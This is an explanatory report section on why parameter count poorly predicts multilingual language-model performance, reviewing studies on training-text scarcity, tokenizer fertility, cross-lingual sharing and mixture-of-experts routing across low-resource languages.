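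The researchers then repeated the experiment with temperature sampling, which gives rare languages a larger share than they have on the web. This time the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and losses in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues concluded that the problem comes from models' limited capacity, together with mixtures that give too much weight to noisy text in rare languages, rather than from the number of languages in itself.

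This is compatible with the scaling law. When languages appear in their natural proportions, the rarest few hundred contribute very little text, so they use little of the model's capacity and barely affect the other languages. The model probably learns little of them, too. A developer can add such languages to the official list with almost no extra parameters, but will need more once each language has enough text to be learned well.

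Two other studies tried to keep the amount of text from distorting the comparison. One, *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), tested models that read text as images, so a tokenizer can't explain the results. The researchers kept the amount of text and compute per language constant as they added languages, but scores in four shared languages still fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on the full set of languages beat all the smaller ones, including those trained on fewer languages. This suggests that capacity matters, but larger models usually do better anyway, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing competition between languages.

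*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) covers a narrower task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. At 12 languages, performance had fallen by about 40% when the total text grew with each new language and by about 52% when the total was capped, so more text reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of too few parameters per language, too little training on each, and direct interference between languages, and the paper groups all three under "capacity".

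### How much room does a language need in theory?

Keeping many languages apart may take very little space. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how long a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, must be to meet two conditions for any number of languages. First, words must have the same pattern of similarities in every language, so that if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same holds in German. Second, each word must be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.

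The proof works by building such a system. Each word's list has two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. "Dog" and "Hund" share a concept part, and "Hund" and "Katze" share a language part. All words in a language have the same language part, so it cannot change which of them are most similar. The language parts of different languages are close enough together that a difference in meaning always outweighs a difference in language.

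Each word then needs extra room only for the language part. The number of possible language parts grows exponentially with their length, so the length has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra numbers per word would be enough for 7,000 languages. Gemma 4 26B-A4B already has about 2,800 numbers per token, so this would be an increase of about 1%.

The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The proof assumes that all languages have the same set of concepts, and it counts only the length of the embeddings. A model also needs weights to store each language's words and grammar, and facts about the places where people speak it. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training would find such an efficient arrangement. In Bafna and colleagues' small experiments, quality still fell as they added languages, though less under favorable training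 conditions. The proof makes it unlikely that models run out of room merely for telling languages apart, so the content of the languages is the more plausible source of crowding.

### A penalty at equal size

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) looked for signs of crowding inside existing models. They compared 20 single-language models, 10 English and 10 Spanish, with four multilingual ones. All 24 are of the BERT type, an older design that reads the words on both sides of a given word and is mostly used to analyze text.

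The test used words with more than one meaning. People had rated how closely related a word's meanings are in two sentences, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers measured how well distances between a model's embeddings predicted those ratings, using 672 sentence pairs in English and 812 in Spanish. They scored each model by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain, which runs from 0 to 1. Larger models scored higher, but multilingual models scored about 0.16 lower than monolingual models of the same size.

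Trott and Rivière tested three possible reasons:

- The embeddings of different words may be bunched more tightly together, which makes meanings harder to distinguish. This was true of the multilingual models in both languages.
- The models may pay less attention to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated". The researchers found this only in Spanish.
- The tokenizer may split words into more pieces. It did so in both languages.

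Together, these three measurements accounted for the whole penalty, in the sense that knowing whether a model was multilingual no longer improved the prediction of its score. Word splitting is the most convincing cause of the three, because it improved the prediction substantially and had the expected effect. Bunching improved the prediction only a little. Attention improved it a lot but had the opposite of the expected effect, since models that attended more to the deciding word did worse.

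That matters for the capacity argument because word splitting reflects a shortage of vocabulary entries, which a developer can fix without enlarging the rest of the model. But the evidence is only correlational. The comparison also didn't control for the amount of English or Spanish text in each model's training data, so the multilingual models may have done worse partly because they were trained on less of each language.

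### Does a shortage of parameters make languages share?

*Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) proposed that extra parameters could hurt a multilingual model. A model with few parameters doesn't have room to store each language separately, so it has to represent what the languages have in common only once. A model with more parameters than it needs could learn each language on its own, and then nothing it learned in one would carry over to the other.

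To test this, they needed two languages with identical structure and no shared words. They copied an easy-to-read English New Testament into "Fake-English", in which every token has a different number but the sentences are otherwise identical. They trained a very small BERT model on both, and then a version 12 times as wide. To measure sharing, they checked how often the model's embeddings matched a word or sentence to its Fake-English counterpart, with 1 as a perfect score.

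The small model scored 0.70 and the large one 0.58. BERT models learn an embedding for each position in a sentence, and normally all languages share these embeddings. When the researchers gave each language its own position embeddings, the small model's score fell to 0.30 and the large one's to 0.01. The large model had learned to predict both languages but had connected almost nothing between them.

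Still, the training text was unusually small, at only 228,000 words, and the large model could practically memorize it. It predicted the training text much better than the small model did, but predicted new text slightly worse. The parameter count therefore has to be judged relative to the amount of text. Dufter and Schütze noted that it would be hard to build a model with too many parameters for the 104 Wikipedias that the original multilingual BERT was trained on. When they moved to real text in English, German and Hindi, they had to use the larger model because the small one performed poorly.

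Later studies of much larger models, however, suggest that languages share some of a model's internal features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and identified the features, or patterns of internal activity, that took part in the answer. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language, and the model then converted the result into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

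This is the opposite of what a simple scarcity theory predicts, but the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in training as well as size. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) provide broader evidence in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which covers 21 open-weight models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. One of their measures takes a token's embedding, finds its five nearest neighbors and checks how many other languages they come from. The score runs from 0, when languages are completely separate, to 1, when they are fully mixed. In BLOOM, a model family trained on 46 languages, the score rose from 0.25 at 560 million parameters to 0.40 at 7.1 billion. Languages were also more mixed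 in the larger models of most other families.

Models that shared more across languages also transferred more between them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. The smaller BLOOM model averaged 44% and the larger one 60%. Across all 21 models, the neighbor measure predicted these scores closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even after the researchers accounted for size. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that languages that are hard to combine interfere less with each other in larger models.

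Conclusions about sharing depend on how researchers measure it, though. Another common measure compares the overall geometry of the embeddings in two languages, and on it the two BLOOM models scored almost the same (0.66 and 0.68). Holmström and colleagues found that this measure did not predict transfer at all. Some measures are unreliable because embeddings tend to cluster in a few directions, which can hide the differences between languages.

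These results don't refute the Fake-English experiment, because modern models learn from so much text that they are far from having spare parameters in that sense, but the results do make the danger look remote in practice. Sharing also depends on much besides size. By the neighbor measure, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, shared more between languages than Qwen3-8B (0.70 against 0.63), and XGLM with 4.5 billion parameters shared slightly more than BLOOM with 7.1 billion (0.44 against 0.40).

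## When do extra parameters fail to help?

Extra parameters help little with a language when the model was trained on too little text in it. The scaling law in the previous section shows why. Its predicted loss has one term for having too few parameters and another for having too little text, and a larger model reduces only the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's size term in some language is 0.2, its data term is 1.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. With ten times the parameters, the size term becomes

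$$0.2 \times 10^{-0.3} \approx 0.1$$

The two terms now add up to 1.1 instead of 1.2, and unlimited parameters would only bring the sum down to 1.0. If $\beta$ is also 0.3, then 42% more text in the language would lower the loss as much as the tenfold increase in size did.

A small model can therefore beat a much larger one that has less text in the language. If the small model's two terms are $S$ and $T$, a rival with $r$ times the parameters and $q$ times the text does better only when

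$$S\,(1 - r^{-\alpha}) > T\,(q^{-\beta} - 1)$$

The left side is the larger model's gain from its size, and the right side is its loss from having less training text. With the numbers above, a model ten times as large loses its advantage once it has 27% less text.

Real differences in the amount of training text are often far greater than that. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that XGLM 4.5B learned from 71 gigabytes of Norwegian but only 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has more native speakers. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training text included only 0.07 megabytes, or a few dozen pages, of Akan, a language with 8.1 million native speakers.

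The formula leaves out cross-lingual transfer, so the shortage may be less severe than the amount of text suggests. It also implies that a larger model always does at least slightly better on the same text, which may not hold when there is very little text, as in Dufter and Schütze's Fake-English experiment.

### Small models for single languages

Chang and colleagues trained Goldfish, a set of 1,154 small models covering 350 languages, with each model trained on only one language. The largest have 125 million parameters and were trained on at most a gigabyte of text, repeated ten times. The researchers adjusted this limit for each language because some scripts take up more bytes. Khmer needs almost four times as many bytes as English for the same content. For datasets of 10 megabytes or less, they used models with only 39 million parameters, since larger ones had shown no advantage on so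 little text.

"Goldfish: Monolingual Language Models for 350 Languages" compares the Goldfish models with four multilingual models on FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. Each model received the first half of a sentence and assigned a probability to the second half. The loss covers the whole second half, so it doesn't matter how many tokens a model's tokenizer splits it into. The first half also gives a multilingual model a chance to identify the language.

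As a baseline, the researchers built a bigram model for each language, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, using counts of how often pairs occur. The table shows how often the Goldfish and bigram models had a lower loss than each large model, in the languages covered by both models being compared.

| Large model | Languages compared | Goldfish better | Bigram model better |
|---|---|---|---|
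| XGLM 4.5B | 102 | 60 | 24 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 32 | 20 |
| MaLA-500 10B | 175 | 111 | 11 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 30 | 2 | 0 |

Goldfish beat all four large models in 98 of 204 languages. XGLM 4.5B did worse in 24% of its languages than a simple bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. BLOOM did worse than the bigram model in 43% of its languages.

The small models' advantage was greatest where text was scarce. In 73 languages with a full gigabyte of Goldfish text, Goldfish and XGLM 4.5B had similar average losses, 76.9 and 78.6. In 22 languages with at least 100 megabytes but less than a gigabyte, their losses averaged 102.7 and 143.9, and even the bigram models did better than XGLM, averaging 132.6.

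XGLM 7.5B did much better against Goldfish, but it covers only 30 languages, most of which have plenty of text. Goldfish used at most a gigabyte of text for any language, so XGLM probably had more text in those languages as well as 60 times the parameters.

These comparisons show that a large parameter count doesn't guarantee even basic competence in a language. They don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training text, their vocabularies and the number of languages that share their weights. A shortage of training text is still the most plausible main cause of the poor results, given how little text in some languages the large models were trained on.

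### Why reasoning is different

Goldfish models were much weaker on reasoning. They scored 28.2% on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. They scored 55.1% on XCOPA and 52.3% on XStoryCloze, two tests of common sense with two options per question. Chang and colleagues compared these results only with multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, most of which were also close to chance. Gemma 3 1B had the clearest lead, with 59.7% on XCOPA and 58.5% on XStoryCloze, but it scored below chance on Belebele.

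The PaLM models are better evidence that size helps with reasoning, because their accuracy on math problems in Swahili rose steeply with size. This seems at first to contradict the two-term explanation, since all the models were trained on the same tiny amount of Swahili text.

Extra parameters probably helped with arithmetic problems in Swahili because a model can learn arithmetic from text in any language. It needs enough Swahili to understand the problem, but it can learn the reasoning from English. The relevant amount of text for learning the reasoning is therefore the total across all languages, which was large enough for extra parameters to be useful. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that large-scale multilingual training may mainly benefit reasoning, because reasoning depends less on the particular language than grammar does.

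Most larger models gained less on the facts known locally in INCLUDE-2.0 because these facts rarely appear in text in any language.

### Have newer models overturned the Goldfish result?

XGLM and BLOOM date from 2022, and newer models have caught up on some tests. Chang and colleagues also tested grammar in 74 languages, using subject-verb pairs from Jumelet and colleagues. Goldfish averaged 78.8%, only slightly above Gemma 3 1B (78.0%) and Llama 3.2 1B (77.4%). A larger teacher model helped train Gemma 3 1B. The XGLM models scored far lower, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version (62.7%) did worse than the 564-million-parameter version (66.6%).

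An average over 74 languages hides a lot of variation, however. Goldfish had the highest score of any model in 25 of them.

The researchers tested no newer models above one billion parameters, but Güven and colleagues did. On their "anymore" pairs, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored only about three points higher on average than the Goldfish models trained on a gigabyte of text, although it has more than 200 times as many parameters.

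That comparison is weak evidence about languages with less text, where the small models had their greatest advantage. Recent large models still do poorly in some of these languages. In Oromo, for example, none did much better than guessing on the INCLUDE-2.0 exams. But these exams require factual knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether a small Oromo model would now predict text better than a large multilingual one.

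### MORENA and African languages

MORENA provides a more recent comparison on text prediction. The South African startup Vambo AI trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 12 African languages, English and French. *Africa's AI moment has arrived* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in September that MORENA had beaten larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The detailed figures below come from the developer through press reports, mainly *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the coverage.

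The developer's main measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

Bits per byte is the loss from the first section, computed with base-2 logarithms and divided by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable on the same text. Lower values are better.

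MORENA scored 1.408 bits per byte, the best of 26 models. A basic Latin letter is one byte, so at that rate a six-letter word takes about 8.4 bits to encode, which is equivalent to giving the word a probability of about 1 in 350.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted the same text less well than MORENA, despite using about 11 times as much computation. MORENA also did better in 8 of the 12 African languages than Lugha-Llama-8B, a Llama model that Princeton researchers had trained further on African languages. A smaller version of MORENA reportedly beat every outside model in tests on 11 African languages.

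The developer estimates the computing cost at about $40,000. MORENA is also cheaper to run because its tokenizer produces fewer tokens. For the same African text, Gemma 3 needs 1.39 times as many tokens and Llama 3.2 1.53 times as many.

These results fit the Goldfish pattern, with a newer and larger comparison model. They also have the same limitation: MORENA and Gemma differ in training text, tokenizer and language coverage, so the comparison shows that other factors can outweigh size but not which ones did. The choice of test text also matters, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training text.

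Bits per byte also doesn't measure whether a model can answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. A model could predict Hausa news articles well and still fail a Hausa math test. Princeton University's *Lugha-Llama* describes tests of knowledge, mathematics and logical inference in African languages. Adding English mathematical text to training improved math scores in those languages. Since English text can raise such scores, the model that best predicts text in African languages may not be the best at these tasks.

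Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning MORENA, or training it further for a particular use, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). Small models can do well after such training. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* describes a 125-million-parameter model for the 11 official written languages of South Africa. After fine-tuning on the single task of turning structured data into isiXhosa sentences, it competed with models more than ten times its size. It scored 20.65 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human-written reference sentences.

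### Recognizing speech sounds

Some abilities don't appear to improve with model size, even in languages with plenty of text. *mPhonBench* (Keller and Glavaš, 2026) tested open-weight models on how words sound, using ten tasks in 58 languages and 19 scripts. In one task, the model converts a written word, such as the German "Schnee", into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each speech sound. In another, it transcribes the spoken word into the same alphabet.

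Performance on the written tasks improved with model size. Mid-sized models matched or beat specialized systems at converting spelling to pronunciation. They could also convert invented words such as "Hofrin", so they had not simply memorized a dictionary. They did worse in underrepresented languages, and a few worked examples in the prompt made up for only part of the difference.

Model size was not linked to how well models recognized sounds from speech, although the best models were competitive with specialized systems. Keller and Glavaš suggest that how developers train the models is a key factor.

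If that is right, the speech comparison did not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in training. A speech model's size didn't help predict how well it recognized sounds, but a larger version of the same model, with the same training, might still do better.

Both tasks require the model to write the same phonetic symbols, but only one requires it to process sound. Extra parameters may improve a model's knowledge of pronunciation without improving its ability to process sound.

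### Persian speech

In *PARSA-Bench*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 16 tasks with Persian audio, from translation to recognizing the meter of classical poems. To help compare models by size, the table gives the scores of the five open-weight models on seven of the tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Chance | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
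|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | – | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Speaker's request | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Comprehension of Wikipedia passages | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Formal or informal speech | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Speaker's emotion | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
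| Poetic meter | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The two pairs of models from the same generation best isolate the effect of size. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B did better than the 3B version on 12 of the 16 tasks, tied on three and did worse on one. Gemma 3n E4B did better than E2B on 14 tasks and worse on two. Many of the differences are small, but larger models clearly tend to do better within a family.

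Parameter count does not reliably predict performance across model families. Gemma 3n E4B beat Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on eight of the ten tasks that involve understanding speech, but did much worse at identifying the speaker's gender and emotion. Despite its name, E4B has more than 4 billion parameters in total.

One of those eight wins depends on whether transcription error rates are compared by median or mean. E4B's median was half that of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (0.50 against 1.00), but its mean was almost four times as high (8.89 against 2.32). This was mainly because E4B got stuck repeating itself on 13% of the recordings.

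Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues argue that when a task depends on accurate transcription, the quality of the audio encoder matters more than the size of the language model. The encoder converts sound into a form the language model can process. Their text-only tests support this. Qwen3-Omni 30B scored 0.46 when identifying a speaker's request from audio and 0.79 when given the written words. The model could interpret most of the requests as text but often failed to recognize the spoken words correctly, and a larger language model would not necessarily fix that.

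Qwen2.5-Omni got worse with size on only one task, telling formal from informal speech, where its score fell from 0.59 to 0.38. With two equally common categories, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33 on this measure. The 7B model probably chose one label nearly every time, so the drop may reflect a bias toward that label more than a loss of ability.

Qwen3-Omni 30B was the only model to score above chance on poetic meter, and the paper describes the ability as absent below that size. But the comparison does not isolate size, because the 30B model is from a newer generation than the other two Qwen models and is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its correct answers were concentrated in a few meters, and the widely used closed models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored at chance.

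### Indian culture

*DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examines how far model size correlates with performance on questions about Indian culture. Each question has an image and four possible answers, and covers a subject such as festivals, food, clothing or monuments. The researchers wrote 2,126 questions in English, adapted some of them into 2,160 harder ones that require reasoning, and used Google's Gemini Pro to translate them all into 14 Indian languages.

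Two of the smallest models, SmolVLM with 256 million parameters and InternVL3 with one billion, often had higher overall accuracy than larger models. Janus-Pro-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gave uneven results despite being many times larger than SmolVLM. The closed model GPT-4o mini did best, but its size is not public. Models built for India also varied widely, with Maya doing well and Chitrarth poorly.

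Maji and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone is not a sufficient predictor. That is fair for choosing between these models, but the comparison can't show that size has no effect, because almost every model comes from a different family, so training data, image processing and tuning varied along with size. InternVL3 is the only family tested at clearly different sizes, 1B and 14B, and they don't compare the two when they discuss size.

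Surprisingly, a 256-million-parameter model outscored models 27 times its size on questions about Indian culture in 15 languages. The multiple-choice format may have helped it. One of the wrong answers was usually unrelated to the subject, so a model could rule it out without knowing much about India. Retesting each model without the image and question would show how much of its score it could get from the answer options alone.

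## How much depends on architecture and tokenization?

MORENA needs fewer tokens than Gemma 3 for the same African-language text, so some of its lead may come from how its tokenizer splits words. Models with equal parameter counts can also differ in how many weights they use per token, whether they reserve some weights for particular languages, and whether they read text in one direction or both. Commercial developers usually change several of these at once, so the best evidence comes from small models that researchers trained to separate their effects.

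### How tokenizers split different languages

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from subwords, which are pieces of words that occur often. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and finds the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text. It makes that pair a new token and repeats until the vocabulary is full. In "cocoa", for example, "co" occurs twice, so merging that pair gives co-co-a. Because the counts cover the whole sample, the languages with the most text get most of the vocabulary, and words in other languages stay in small pieces.

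A tokenizer built mainly from English text would probably have a token for each word in "The children are drinking milk". It might split the Swahili translation, "Watoto wanakunywa maziwa", into W-atoto wan-ak-un-ywa maz-iwa (an invented split, for illustration). The English sentence then has five tokens for five words, a fertility of 1, while the Swahili has eight tokens for three words, a fertility of about 2.7.

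But the Swahili sentence is only 1.6 times as long in tokens, because "wanakunywa" alone means "they are drinking". Fertility therefore exaggerates the disadvantage of languages with long words, and token counts for translated sentences give a fairer comparison. Even so, Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, analyzed the tokenizers of ten popular models and found that a sentence in a low-resource language generally takes several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English.

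Developers can reduce fertility by adding tokens to the vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that adding 32,000 tokens lowered fertility from 2.05 to 1.66 in Hindi and from 4.97 to 2.77 in Malayalam. But a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee low fertility. DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, yet *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) places the model among those with the highest fertility on Ukrainian text.

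### What a large vocabulary costs

In a model that represents each token with 2,048 numbers, the embedding table for a vocabulary of 256,000 entries takes

$$256{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \approx 524 \text{ million parameters}$$

and twice as many if the model has a separate output table.

Vocabulary size can distort size comparisons between small models. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text, and for the same number of tokens, but gave each the tokenizer of a different existing model. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, point out that these models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because of vocabulary alone. The largest has 77% more parameters than the smallest, but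 the layers that process the text are the same size in both.

The extra billion parameters brought no reliable benefit. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher, but after correction for multiple tests the relationship was significant only in Italian. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma tokenizers all have about 256,000 entries, yet the models that use them ranked far apart. The parameter count without embeddings is therefore probably the fairer measure of size for small multilingual models.

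### Does high fertility cause low scores?

Models tend to score lower in languages with high fertility. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on exam questions in five subjects that native speakers had translated into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, it fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility. All 50 lines sloped downward, and 12 of the slopes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

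The 50 results all come from the same 16 languages, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be. The larger problem, which Lundin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a language with little text online gets few vocabulary entries and also gives the model little to learn from. High fertility could therefore result from scarce data without itself harming performance.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses two measures of how a model internally represents its role as an assistant in different languages. In a regression that included both tokenizer fertility and each language's share of the web, web share predicted both measures. Fertility no longer predicted one of them and had a weaker link to the other. Neither measures accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence that tokenization may matter less than web share to how well a model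 handles a language.

*LAMB* (2026) compares models with 12 different tokenizers and finds that their scores on identifying parts of speech in Latin fall as fertility (tokens per word) rises, with a correlation of −0.94. The LAMB model itself is an exception. It has both the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and the highest scores, and its developers built its tokenizer from different text than they used to train the model. Low fertility may therefore mostly indicate that a model learned from text similar to the test.

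*TokEval* (Meister, 2026), however, cites two studies that found direct effects of tokenization. In one, giving a string its own vocabulary entry instead of splitting it into two tokens raised the probability a model assigned to it by up to 17 times. In the other, from 2021, replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks. The effect was about as large as that of differences in the amount of training text.

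### Changing only the tokenizer

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the largest controlled test. They trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each of 54 tokenizers, on the same mixture of 31 languages, and measured bits per byte on translated sentences. The choice of tokenizer affected results in every language, and it mattered more for languages with less training text.

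The effects were small next to the differences between languages. The language being predicted accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, leaving 0.6% for everything else, including the tokenizer. This comparison somewhat understates the tokenizer's relative importance, because scripts need different numbers of bytes per character, which alone changes bits per byte from one language to another. But the absolute effects were small too. The most damaging single change, building the tokenizer from English text only, raised the average by 0.039 bits per byte, or about 3%.

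Within a language, tokenizers with higher fertility generally gave worse predictions. In Meister's similar experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in fertility was associated with an extra 0.018 bits per byte. This may partly reflect differences in the amount of training text, because all the models trained on roughly the same number of tokens, and a tokenizer that fits more text into each token lets the model learn from more text. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for this, text per token was significantly related to prediction quality under only one of four adjustment methods.

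Giving a neglected language more of the vocabulary can worsen a model's predictions for it, which suggests that high fertility is not the main problem. Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer from a sample in which the languages with the least model training text had the largest shares. Tamil had the largest share of all, and the model's predictions worsened more for Tamil than for any other language, by 0.267 bits per byte. The increase was about half as large without repeated training text. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for all the new vocabulary entries.

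Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, used a gentler method that builds the tokenizer step by step, each time adding a token for whichever language currently needs the most tokens for the same content. This reduced inequality in token counts between languages by up to 89%. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one with a tokenizer that used this rule for half of its steps. Across 22 languages, the second model did better in 14 and worse in 6, but most differences were within the margin of error. Many scores were only a few points above guessing, so the tests might have missed a real improvement.

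These experiments suggest that fertility is mainly a sign of scarce data, with a smaller effect of its own. Lopardo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tokenizer statistics in general after examining 29 of them, including fertility, in 159 models and nine languages. None reliably predicted scores, and adding any one of them to a model's total parameter count explained at most 1.5% more of the variation in scores.

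Tokenizer choice as a whole matters more than any single statistic. Among the 14 otherwise identical models, the best and worst differed by 4.5 points on average within a language. Some of that difference may reflect the amount of training text, since 100 billion tokens correspond to 278 gigabytes with one tokenizer and 471 with another. Qwen 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 19.8 points on INCLUDE-2.0. The comparison is rough because the tests are different and the 14 models are much weaker, but a tokenizer seems unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

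High fertility has a more certain effect on computation. Text split into twice as many tokens takes about twice as much computation and fills the model's context window twice as fast. Lundin and colleagues say training costs four times as much, but a fourfold increase applies only to attention, which compares each token with the others, and only if the sequences become twice as long. Even if computation only doubles, extra vocabulary is worthwhile for a large model. The Indic model's added tokens take up about half a percent of its parameters and lower average fertility in eight languages by 39%.

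### How mixture-of-experts models divide languages

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router gives every expert a score for the current token. The token goes only to the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is a weight based on the router's score. During training, the router learns where to send tokens, and developers do not assign experts to languages. Training usually includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others.

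Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same passages, in English and 12 other languages, through four open-weight models and compared which experts handled each version. Different languages went to different experts in the first and last layers but mostly shared experts in the middle layers. This fits other evidence that models convert each language into a common internal form, work on that, and then convert the result back.

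This sharing breaks down in languages that a model handles badly. The models routed Bambara to different experts from English throughout, and they did little better than guessing on a reading test in Bambara. The more a language's routing in the middle layers differed from English's, the lower the model's reading score, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

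Plenty of training text could produce both good routing and good performance, so the researchers also changed the routing directly. They identified the experts that a model used most for mathematics or medicine in English, then raised those experts' routing scores in the middle layers when the model answered questions in other languages. Accuracy rose by 1–2% across three models and more than 15 languages. Doing the same in other layers, or with experts that specialized in non-English text, lowered accuracy. Routing therefore affects performance somewhat, but correcting it after training closes only a small part of the gap.

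Bandarkar and colleagues also found that non-English text relies on fewer experts than English text does, especially in the last layers. They attribute this to training mostly on English text while penalizing uneven use of experts, which spreads English over many of them. Such a model's total parameter count may therefore overstate the capacity available to a language like Bengali.

### Do total or active parameters predict scores better?

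Gemma 4 gives a rough way to compare the two counts. On MMMLU, its mixture-of-experts model scored 58% of the way from the dense 12B model to the dense 31B. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size between those two, the dense model that would match it has about

$$12 \times \left(\frac{31}{12}\right)^{0.58} \approx 21 \text{ billion parameters}$$

That is close to the mixture-of-experts model's total of 25.2 billion and more than five times its 3.8 billion active parameters.

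Alibaba's models show the opposite pattern. In the Qwen 3.5 family, a dense 27B model nearly matches one with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. Qwen 3.6 has a mixture-of-experts version with 35 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters. On the agent tasks of Caciolai and colleagues, this version had a wider gap between English and other languages than the dense 27B version, and the widest of the seven agents. Neither total nor active parameter count consistently predicts multilingual scores across these two families.

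One reason may be that extra experts in a mixture-of-experts model help only with enough training text. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so each expert learns from less text than a dense layer would. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models after 200 million training tokens, but better after 4 billion. These models were very small and not multilingual.

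Adding experts to a model without adding training text leaves less text per parameter. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a dense Greek-English model and a 32-expert one both use about 122 million parameters per token and train on 3 billion tokens. Both get about 25 tokens per active parameter, but the 32-expert model has 759 million parameters in total, so it gets about 4 tokens for each of them. The paper describes the added capacity as heavily undertrained. The shortage should be worse for a language that makes up a small part of the training text, unless it can share experts with languages that have more text.

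With enough training, a mixture-of-experts model can even beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result when training compute and data are also equal, as long as the share of active parameters is in a suitable range. Such a model uses less compute per token, so it can process more tokens with the same compute, and the researchers reused text to provide the extra tokens. The result isn't specifically about multilingual ability.

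### Separate parameters for each language

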